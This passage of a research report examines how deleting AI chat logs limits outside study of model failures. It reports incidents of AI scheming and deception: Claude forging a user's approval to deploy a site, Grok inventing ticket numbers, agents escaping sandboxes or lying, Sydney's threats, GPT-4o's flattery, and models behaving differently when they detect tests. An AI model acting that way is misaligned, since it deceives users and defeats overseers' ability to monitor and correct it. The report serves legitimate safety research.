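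A user's control can also end with the donation. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of ChatGPT histories, stated that the researchers could not delete a donated history later because they kept no link between participants and their files. This protects donors' identities but takes away their right to change their minds. Karnam and colleagues instead promised to delete their whole collection within three years of finishing the project, after which nobody will be able to check their results against the original chats.

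Roy Chowdhury and Garimella see donation as a prototype for monitoring AI without needing the company's permission, the way regulators monitor medicines after approving them. But Moore and colleagues, who had to find participants through a support group, public announcements and word of mouth, still want companies to share anonymised cases with independent researchers. They also ask for borderline cases, in which the conversation looks worrying but nobody has reported harm, so users are unlikely to volunteer them.

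## How much outside research loses when chats disappear

The four views of deletion disagree first about whether outsiders could ever have read the deleted chats. If they couldn't, research loses little, but it loses more if users would have posted the chats, donated them or produced them in court. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this loss. The best indirect evidence comes from studies of conversations that people made public. It suggests that outsiders lose much more from being denied access to chats than from deletion, except with AI agents, whose logs disappear quickly.

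### Counting failures that users post

The most ambitious study of this kind, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), looked for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its user or developer does not share. It also counted milder behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and had no access to any provider's records.

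The researchers began by searching X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, and contain an image or a shared link to a chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, then discarded clearly irrelevant posts. It removed 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but its glossary defines them as reports that may or may not be credible.

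Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including any text in the images, and scored each from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence scored 2. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot for which scheming or related behavior was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

Many of those posts described the same incidents. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, then merged groups if their wording was close enough and they concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They counted 698 separate incidents, of which 516 scored 5 and one scored 8.

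In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then claimed the user had sent the message. In another, Grok told a user for months that human teams were reviewing suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and it made up ticket numbers and deadlines. A user can prove a deception like Grok's only with months of chat history.

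The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole rise. But several popular agents came out during those months, and twice as many users would see about twice as many failures even if the agents behaved no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, because they do not know how many sessions went well.

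The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which it set up in February 2026 with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in total by 9 August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News reports describe the total as a figure for 2026, although the Centre's first study started with posts from October 2025.

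The later figures make the trend look less steady. Incidents peaked at 10.5 a day in March, fell to an average of about 5 a day in June, and reached 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Models may have behaved worse in July than in June, but a popular new product or a burst of interest on X could produce the same rise. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the researchers call the picture partial because it relies on public posts. The researchers want AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

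Still, the method finds incidents that older methods miss. The AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. The OECD's monitor also works from news reports, and it covers the whole July increase in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). News outlets rarely report that an agent deleted someone's files, so without the user's post there would usually be no public record of it.

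### What a screenshot can prove

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat by editing the text on the page before capturing it. It is even easier to tell the model what to say and then crop out the instruction. A shared link is better evidence because the page comes from the provider's own server and usually shows much more of the conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that such links cannot be doctored. But screenshots can also show what an agent did in a command-line window, and those sessions may have no link to share.

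To keep out fakes, the researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They tested its judgment on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. Claude therefore judges how convincing a post looks about as well as an expert does, but the test couldn't measure whether either can detect a skilful fake, because nobody knew for certain which posts were genuine.

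One screenshot appeared to show a Claude model hiding its reasoning from a second model that was supposed to summarise it for the user. If genuine, it would be one of the most important findings in the study, but the researchers could not verify it. The company's log could confirm or refute the image while the log exists, but nobody can check once both the company and the user have deleted the session.

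The incident that scored 8, the best-supported case in the collection, did not have this problem because it hardly depended on a private chat record. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The proposal and the blog post were public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions.

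Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a cluster of them shows the regulator where to look. A doctor's files usually still exist when the regulator asks for them, but an AI agent's session may be gone by the time anyone follows up a post about it. Deletion can therefore make each report harder to check without reducing the number of reports.

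### Incidents that came from the companies

METR, the group that examined OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, collects a smaller and better-documented set of cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

METR (2026) grades every case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each level.

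Overreach and deception occurred together in 25 cases, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, which requires someone to keep the logs and read them.

The catalogue depends very little on users. Of its 44 cases, METR found 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. The catalogue would have lost 26 cases if the companies had published nothing and told METR nothing. It would probably be the same even if every ChatGPT user had deleted every chat.

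Relying on companies to disclose their failures also distorts comparisons between them. Anthropic accounts for seven times as many public cases as OpenAI, but a company that reports its failures in detail will look worse in such a list than one that does not. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more serious incidents.

The number of undisclosed episodes could be very large. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Many of these episodes may turn out to be trivial. The companies have the logs, but other researchers can't judge the episodes because access is closed.

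### The open collections

Researchers who want ordinary conversations as well as alarming ones use a handful of open collections. The best known is WildChat, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute put two free chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. According to *WildChat* (2024), visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement on collecting and sharing their data, then confirm it, before they could type anything.

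This consent is unusually clear, but the offer attracted atypical users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some had little money, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the model's limits with forbidden requests. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the set-up may have encouraged people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks, which they could do without linking the conversation to an account.

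The latest release, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version omits conversations that a filter flagged as toxic. The name refers to 4.8 million conversations, but *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts about 3.2 million in the WildChat data it uses for comparison. If the filter explains the difference, a third of the collection exists but is missing from the public version. A researcher looking for cases where a model helped with something dangerous or abused its user would start with those chats.

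LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between about 210,000 people and 25 models. They come from a website where visitors could try out chatbots or compare two and vote for the better answer. Visitors first had to accept terms that allowed the operators to release their chats. Both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat have odd concentrations of particular uses. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing the two collections, found a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster in WildChat of people writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

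ShareGPT was a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Its successors collect chats that are already public. Yan and colleagues collected theirs from shared links to conversations with five chatbots. *@GrokSet* (2026) gathered threads on X in which users called on Grok's official account between March and October 2025, and replaced the users' names with codes. These users had chosen to make their chats public, but nobody had asked them about research.

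| Collection | Size | How people agreed | Who is likely to be over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | About 3.2 million conversations in the open version | Two consent screens | Heavy users, and people avoiding an account |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Terms of the website | People curious about comparing models |
| ShareGPT | About 94,000 conversations | Uploaded their own chats | People with something to show |
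| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Created a public link; not asked about research | People who share links, mostly to ChatGPT |
| @GrokSet | 182,707 threads | Posted on X; not asked about research | People arguing or joking in front of an audience |

Researchers have found some failures in these collections. Yan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether chatbots fully met each user request. The rates were 88% for Claude, 83% for ChatGPT, 77% for Gemini and 67% for Perplexity, an AI search service. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.3% of Grok's messages as toxic, compared with 4.0% of its users' messages and 2.9% of ChatGPT's.

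These figures come from chats that people chose to share, so they don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. People may share a chat because it went well or because it went so badly that it was funny, but they have little reason to share a dull answer with a mistake in it. The result for Claude also rests on a small sample, since the whole collection has only 946 Claude conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studied how users question chatbots' answers, left Claude out because the Claude records did not fit the format of the others.

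WildChat has a different weakness. Its users gave no ratings, so researchers must work out for themselves which answers were bad. If the chatbot wrongly approves a painkiller and the user doesn't return to complain, the transcript looks like one from a satisfied user.

### How different the collections are

The same measurement can give quite different results in different collections. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's messages and 6.05% of users' messages in the original WildChat, compared with 3.2% and 2.9% in ShareChat. The collections also cover different models and dates, so the gap isn't due only to differences in who shared which chats. But a researcher with only one of these collections could easily mistake its rates for those of chatbots in general.

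Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested how far such differences go, using 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections. After removing giveaways such as redaction labels, they trained a simple classifier to guess which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's words. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

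Adjusting a skewed collection to match a more typical one in topic and other usual categories leaves most of the difference between them in place. Suh and Chang tested this by picking conversations so that pairs of collections matched in topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length. The classifier still chose correctly between the two collections in 75% to 83% of cases, against 50% for guessing, so they differ in ways that these categories do not capture.

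This affects judgments about models as well as users. Suh and Chang also trained models to imitate the users in each collection and had these simulated users talk to AI assistants. The assistants' scores, and the gaps between them, changed substantially with the collection used to train the simulated users. An assistant can therefore look better or worse than its rival depending on whose chats were available.

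### The shared links of 2025

For a while in 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines find it. At the end of July, people noticed that Google was returning thousands of these chats. Some were intimate, and many users had apparently not understood what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked to remove the conversations from search results.

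The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, had already stored many of them. That November, The Washington Post used archived copies to analyze 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. It found that ChatGPT began its answers with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as with some form of "no". That fits other evidence of sycophancy, although people may prefer to share chats in which the model agreed with them.

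A chat removed from search results still opens for anyone who has its address, but a researcher who doesn't know the address cannot find it. If the user then deletes the link, the page survives only if an archive has copied it. OpenAI's change mainly removed chats from search results, which was a sensible correction for users but made the chats much harder for outsiders to discover.

Yan and colleagues got around the difficulty by searching the archive for addresses that begin the way ChatGPT's shared links do, and did the same for the other chatbots. They then opened each page in an automated browser and saved the conversation. The collection presumably lacks any conversation whose owner removed the link before the browser opened it, including any that showed a failure the owner regretted making public.

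A researcher could measure at least one kind of deletion by taking all the archived chat addresses, or all the shared chat links cited in scientific papers and computer code, and counting how many still open. Repeating the count every few months would show how fast the links stop working. There is no established figure for this yet. The count would cover only chats that someone had once made public.

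### Two equally common failures

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the public record can mislead. Suppose chatbots give bad advice about an embarrassing symptom 1,000 times, and coding agents invent test results 1,000 times. Users delete half of the symptom conversations and share 1% of the rest. Nobody deletes the coding sessions, and programmers share 10% of them.

The number of cases that outsiders see is the number that occurred, multiplied by the share that survives and by the share of survivors that users release:

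- Symptom: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5
- Coding: 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 100

Someone who counted public cases would conclude that invented test results were 20 times as common as bad medical advice, even though the two were equally common. Deletion accounts for a factor of two in this error, and reluctance to share accounts for a factor of ten. If the users with the symptom had deleted nothing, outsiders would have seen 10 cases of bad medical advice instead of 5, still far fewer than the 100 cases of invented test results.

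Even the factor of two may be too high, because it is based on the assumption that people who deleted their chats would have been as willing to share them as people who kept theirs. Someone who deletes a conversation out of embarrassment was probably never going to post it. If none of the 500 deleted chats would have been shared, this kind of research lost nothing when they were deleted. Deletion would still matter to a court or an auditor, who can read a chat without the user volunteering it.

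Deletion does more damage when a failure is rare, because outsiders may then miss it completely. Suppose the bad advice occurred only 100 times, and each user whose chat remains has a 1% chance of sharing it. The probability that nobody shares a case is about 37% with no deletion and about 61% if half the chats are deleted. The extra records matter because a single good one is enough to show that the failure exists.

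Changes in how often people report failures can also distort trends. If the share of programmers who post their agents' failures rises from 2% to 10%, the public count rises fivefold even if the number of failures stays the same. Nobody knows what that share was in October 2025 or March 2026, so increased posting could explain some or all of the 4.9-fold rise reported in *Scheming in the wild*. Comparing that rise with the growth in other posts helps account for this, but people may have become more eager to post about agents in particular.

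### How much of the loss is due to deletion

Deletion probably had little effect on the number of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, because a user who is shocked by an answer can immediately take a screenshot, which survives even if the provider later deletes the chat. Most of the under-reporting they describe has other causes. Some users do not notice that anything went wrong, others work for employers who forbid them to share transcripts, and many have no account on X.

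ChatGPT and Claude keep ordinary chats until the user deletes them, so the providers' deletion schedules remove few chats that users wanted to keep. The losses come from temporary chats and from users' own deletions. No one outside the companies knows how many chats are lost in these ways or what proportion of them contained a model failure.

Outside researchers probably lose more from the deletion of coding agent logs than from any other deletion described so far. With default settings, the user's log of a Claude Code session and Anthropic's copy can both be gone after about a month. Coding agents produce many of the incidents that people report, and the damage can take time to surface. A programmer who discovers in June that an agent faked a test in April may have the faulty code but no record of what the agent said or did. The programmer could prevent this by changing one setting in advance.

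The effect of embarrassment is easier to estimate, though only roughly. In the Character.AI survey, only about a fifth of participants handed over their chats for $20. The share who would post the same chats publicly for nothing must be far lower, but nobody has measured it. Nobody knows, either, how many genuine screenshots Claude rejected as doubtful in *Scheming in the wild*, or how many fakes it accepted.

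Closed access causes the largest loss that outsiders can see. The companies hold the records of the tens of thousands of episodes that Axios described, as well as nearly all the ordinary conversations of more than a billion people. Keeping those records longer would not by itself let outside researchers read them.

Only a provider can measure how much deletion affects the failure rates that outside researchers find. Before erasing the chats that users have deleted, OpenAI could search a sample of them for failures, run the same search on a sample of kept chats, and publish the two rates without releasing anyone's text. The sampling test that Judge Wang asked for in the New York Times case had a similar purpose. If the rates were close, researchers could safely study the chats that remain. If failures were several times as common in deleted chats, every study of surviving chats would understate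 how often models fail, and the companies' own totals might too.

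## Whether a failure can be reproduced once its record is gone

Researchers lose little when a chat is deleted if they can make the model fail the same way again. With ordinary software, a programmer can usually repeat a bug by entering the same input. Chatbots are harder to test because the same question can get a different answer a minute later, and the user never sees much of what shaped the first answer.

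### How many tries a rare failure takes

A language model writes an answer in small pieces. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random, favouring more likely ones. The man on the blood thinner might therefore have got a correct warning if he had asked Claude about the painkiller again.

If an answer goes wrong with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is very close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Typing them in at one a minute would take 500 hours, not counting the time needed to check the answers.

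By the same arithmetic, a tester who repeats a prompt 300 times and sees no failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

However, p depends on what the tester types. Suppose Claude approves a dangerous combination in 1 of every 10,000 chats about medicines, but in 1 of 5 when the question uses the man's wording. A tester who had his chat would need 14 tries, while one who knew only that such a failure existed might need tens of thousands.

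### Conditions the tester cannot see

The formula also assumes that the model stays the same between tries. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year without changing its name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation.

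The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, and the user normally can't read it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt in April 2025. A tester can automate thousands of questions through the API, but the API does not supply the consumer app's system prompt or the user's saved memories.

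OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Someone testing from a new account would miss those cases.

If the chatbot searched the web, the pages it read may have changed since. Agents are even harder to test because one session can include hundreds of actions that read or alter files. To repeat the session, a tester needs the conversation and the files as they were at the time.

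### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine and based on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Within days it was threatening and insulting some testers, and it often called itself Sydney, an internal code name. On 14 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. It told him that it wanted to be alive, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose (2023) described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and the newspaper published the whole transcript.

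Bing Chat users could not save their chats at launch, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat finally starts rolling out its long requested chat history*. The history feature arrived in May, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Finally Adds History to Bing Chat, along with Knowledge Cards* (2023). The public record of Sydney therefore consists of what testers copied at the time. An Associated Press reporter described a chat in which Bing compared him to Hitler, according to LAist. A user of the forum LessWrong compiled many of the clearest examples, which the newsletter *AI #1* shortened and republished. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) lists the main posts from those weeks and marks one as deleted, so this record is shrinking too.

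The interface also erased messages after showing them. At least three times in Roose's chat, Bing wrote something alarming, such as a list of destructive acts, and the interface then replaced it with a bland refusal. The transcript has only a bracketed description of each missing message. When Roose asked to see the first one again, Bing refused. The philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording captioned "Watch as Sydney/Bing threatens me then deletes its message" (Lazar, 2023). A screen recording could capture text that would be missing from a copy of the finished chat.

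According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the company had already found that the odd replies tended to appear in sessions of 15 or more questions. On 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation, it limited sessions to five questions, so outsiders could no longer recreate the conditions in which the failure had occurred. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* reported that Bing also began ending conversations about Sydney, and that Reddit users tried without success to bring the character back.

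Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If 1 in 100 of those went badly wrong, the rate across all chats would be 1 in 10,000. A tester whose chats had the usual mix of lengths would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but a tester who ran only long chats would need about 300. The length of the chat may therefore have been the most useful detail in Roose's transcript for anyone trying to reproduce the failure.

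Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had reported very similar behaviour on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022, including the reply "You are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, according to Mollman's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023), but Microsoft confirmed that it had tested earlier versions of Sydney in India. Gupta's post was public for three months before it attracted wide attention.

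### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise, some of it for people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders had about three days to use the model before the first change. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so few people could have planned to compare the two versions.

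After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT and restored an earlier one, outside researchers could test the restored version and other models for flattery. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined whether the restored version still had the problem. But outside researchers could not run the withdrawn version to measure how much worse it had been.

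OpenAI could still run that version and had evidence that users' chats did not contain. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, software adjusts the model to favour answers that earn higher rewards. OpenAI's early view was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well and the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

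Outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's account for much of this. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on abnormal AI behaviour, cites OpenAI's public communications as its source for the episode. Users' memories can't replace chat records. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user recalls that the "April release" of GPT-4o "wasn't sycophantic". The user may have meant a different version or misremembered, and only dated chats could show which.

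Many such chats probably survive in users' histories. If the files that 300 people donated for *Bowling with ChatGPT* all covered 25 to 28 April, they would contain nearly 800 conversations from those four days at the donors' average rate. Researchers could measure the change without running the old model by comparing the replies in those conversations with replies the same people received in the weeks before and after. The preservation order in the New York Times case may also have saved some chats that users had deleted, but outside researchers cannot read them.

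### When the provider withdraws a model

Even a well-documented test cannot be repeated once the provider shuts down the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The model had been available for 641 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Since ChatGPT's release, nearly half of such papers have used a closed model, one that outsiders cannot download, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of the papers using closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its maker has since deprecated, and a third used one that has already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so readers often cannot tell which one was used. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility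 Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern about medical research, where OpenAI's models made up about two-thirds of those tested in more than 4,600 clinical studies.

A study can quickly become impossible to repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its original plan were no longer available when queried, and that four of the eight models in its main results were gone a month after being measured. One of those four was Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published, so someone with suitable hardware could still run a copy, though not through the same service. For this reason, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) suggests running an open model alongside a commercial one. This protects the study's general conclusions, but the open model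 cannot reproduce a failure peculiar to the commercial one.

Once a model is gone, its chats are the only evidence of how it behaved. A provider could erase chats with less loss to research if it kept the retired model and let approved outsiders run it.

### Failures that come back

Many failures are not limited to a single model version that is no longer available. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a wide range of models, including the leading ones of September 2026, by counting the considerations they offered for and against whatever a person was already inclined to do. Every model offered more considerations for than against, with no significant trend after 2024. Researchers can therefore study flattery today without any chats from April 2025.

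Controlled tests can also identify causes that a transcript doesn't reveal. Scott had Roose's account of the conversation, but said he did not know why Bing had declared its love. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun the model many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the length of the chat, the user's tone or the system prompt. A tester could ask Claude the painkiller question 100 times with the blood thinner in its memory summary and 100 times without it. If the wrong answer was much more common without it, the missing fact would be a likely cause. The man's own chat contains only one answer, given under one set of conditions, so it cannot provide that comparison.

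Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one, so a failure that researchers cannot reproduce in a test may still be happening to users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations.

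### Replaying old chats on new models

To make tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the model's last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast that OpenAI can compare with real traffic after the release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed chats as tests, almost the same share as for real chats.

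For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They mainly blame differences between the replay set-up and the live service. OpenAI's own engineers were wrong by a factor of 21 even though they had the model, the chats and the system prompt, so an outsider who fails to reproduce a fault should not conclude that it never happened.

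The replays need the user's messages and the earlier part of the conversation, but not the reply under test. They also work best with recent chats, so a company could delete each batch after a month or two and collect another. Checking the method against earlier releases requires keeping chats longer. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had refused to let it train on their data, so the forecasts may miss failures that are more common in those excluded chats. Williams and colleagues also warn that future privacy changes could alter which chats are available.

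Replaying an agent's work requires more. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team used about 120,000 employee sessions for which it had the complete code. A second model simulated the result of each command. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The replay works only if all of that material survives.

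Outsiders can use public chats instead. Two OpenAI researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 on five newer models for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). By the 3/p rule, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs three times in 100,000. Their estimates of failure rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Prompts that people had agreed to share before GPT-5.1 existed made that model produce calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

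Sheahan and Carroll found that the method's errors were about 37 times as large for failures linked to agents as for other kinds. They also ran the models with OpenAI's full safety system, which an outsider would not have, and only OpenAI's private data could show how accurate the estimates were.

### Which failures need the original record

Researchers can usually do without the original chat when a failure is common, occurs in short conversations and affects models that are still available. Flattery and invented facts are examples. For a rare failure in a current model, the user's messages are the most valuable part of the record, because they show a tester which prompts to try. The model's replies matter less, since the tester can generate new ones.

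The full record of a failure is hard to replace when the failure depended on a model version that has been withdrawn, a long chat history or files that have since changed. *Scheming in the wild* reports that Grok invented ticket numbers for months, which would be very difficult to recreate from a description. An agent's destructive command may make sense only when read with the error message that came just before it. Researchers also need a sample of a retired model's chats to measure how often it failed in ordinary use.

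No experiment can establish what a model told a particular person. A man might say that Claude gave him a wrong answer about a painkiller. If a tester gets the same answer next year, that shows he could have received it. If Claude answers correctly every time, Anthropic may have fixed the fault in the meantime. A court deciding whether Claude misled him needs the record of his chat.

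## Whether chats can be made safe to share

Privacy and outside research would conflict much less if a provider could remove the user's identity from a chat without removing the model's failure. Software can take out names and phone numbers. But what users say has happened to them can also identify them, and the model's mistake may not make sense without those details.

### What remains when the names are gone

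Suppose the man on the blood thinner had typed this message, and software had then removed the names:

> I teach woodwork at the only secondary school on [PLACE], and I've been on a blood thinner since my heart valve operation in March. My knee is still bad from the ferry accident. [NAME] at the pharmacy is away until Monday. Can I take ibuprofen?

Few islands have just one secondary school and a recent ferry accident. The local paper probably covered the accident, and the school's website probably lists its staff. If two islands fit and each has one woodwork teacher, a reader can look for the teacher with a bad knee. A reader who identifies him also learns about his heart from the chat.

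*RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation software, separates direct identifiers, such as a phone number, from indirect ones, such as a job or home town, which identify someone only in combination. If an attacker recovers a direct identifier, the test counts the person as re-identified. Otherwise it estimates the risk from the indirect ones. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which adapts the test to Malaysia, sets the limit at a one-in-five chance of re-identification, so each person's details should also fit at least four others. The woodwork teacher's risk, at one in two, is above that limit.

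An editor could cut his message down to "I'm on a blood thinner. Can I take ibuprofen?" and Claude's approval would still be plainly wrong. Researchers cannot judge other failures after such cuts. If a chatbot encourages a user to believe that colleagues are plotting against her, a researcher needs to know what the colleagues did and when, and those facts identify her.

### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for use in research. It had replaced account names with numbers, but each person kept the same number across three months of searches. Reporters at The New York Times traced user 4417749 through searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people named Arnold. They found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also looked up illnesses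 on behalf of friends, so a stranger could easily have drawn false conclusions about her health. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available.

Chat histories give a reader more information about the user. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Before filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in their collection contained personal information. They removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked an open model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

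The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. If they did, the country result is more impressive. The model also relied heavily on stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly classify any user aged 45 or over. Such guesses do not name anyone, but they shorten the list of candidates, and a wrong guess can link a chat to the wrong person.

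### The Anthropic interviews

AI agents have made the reporters' kind of detective work cheap. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and linked six to specific publications. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

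Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for most of the interviews included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed to you", and someone who read that could reasonably have expected more protection. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share data with selected researchers or journalists, in line with the choices participants make.

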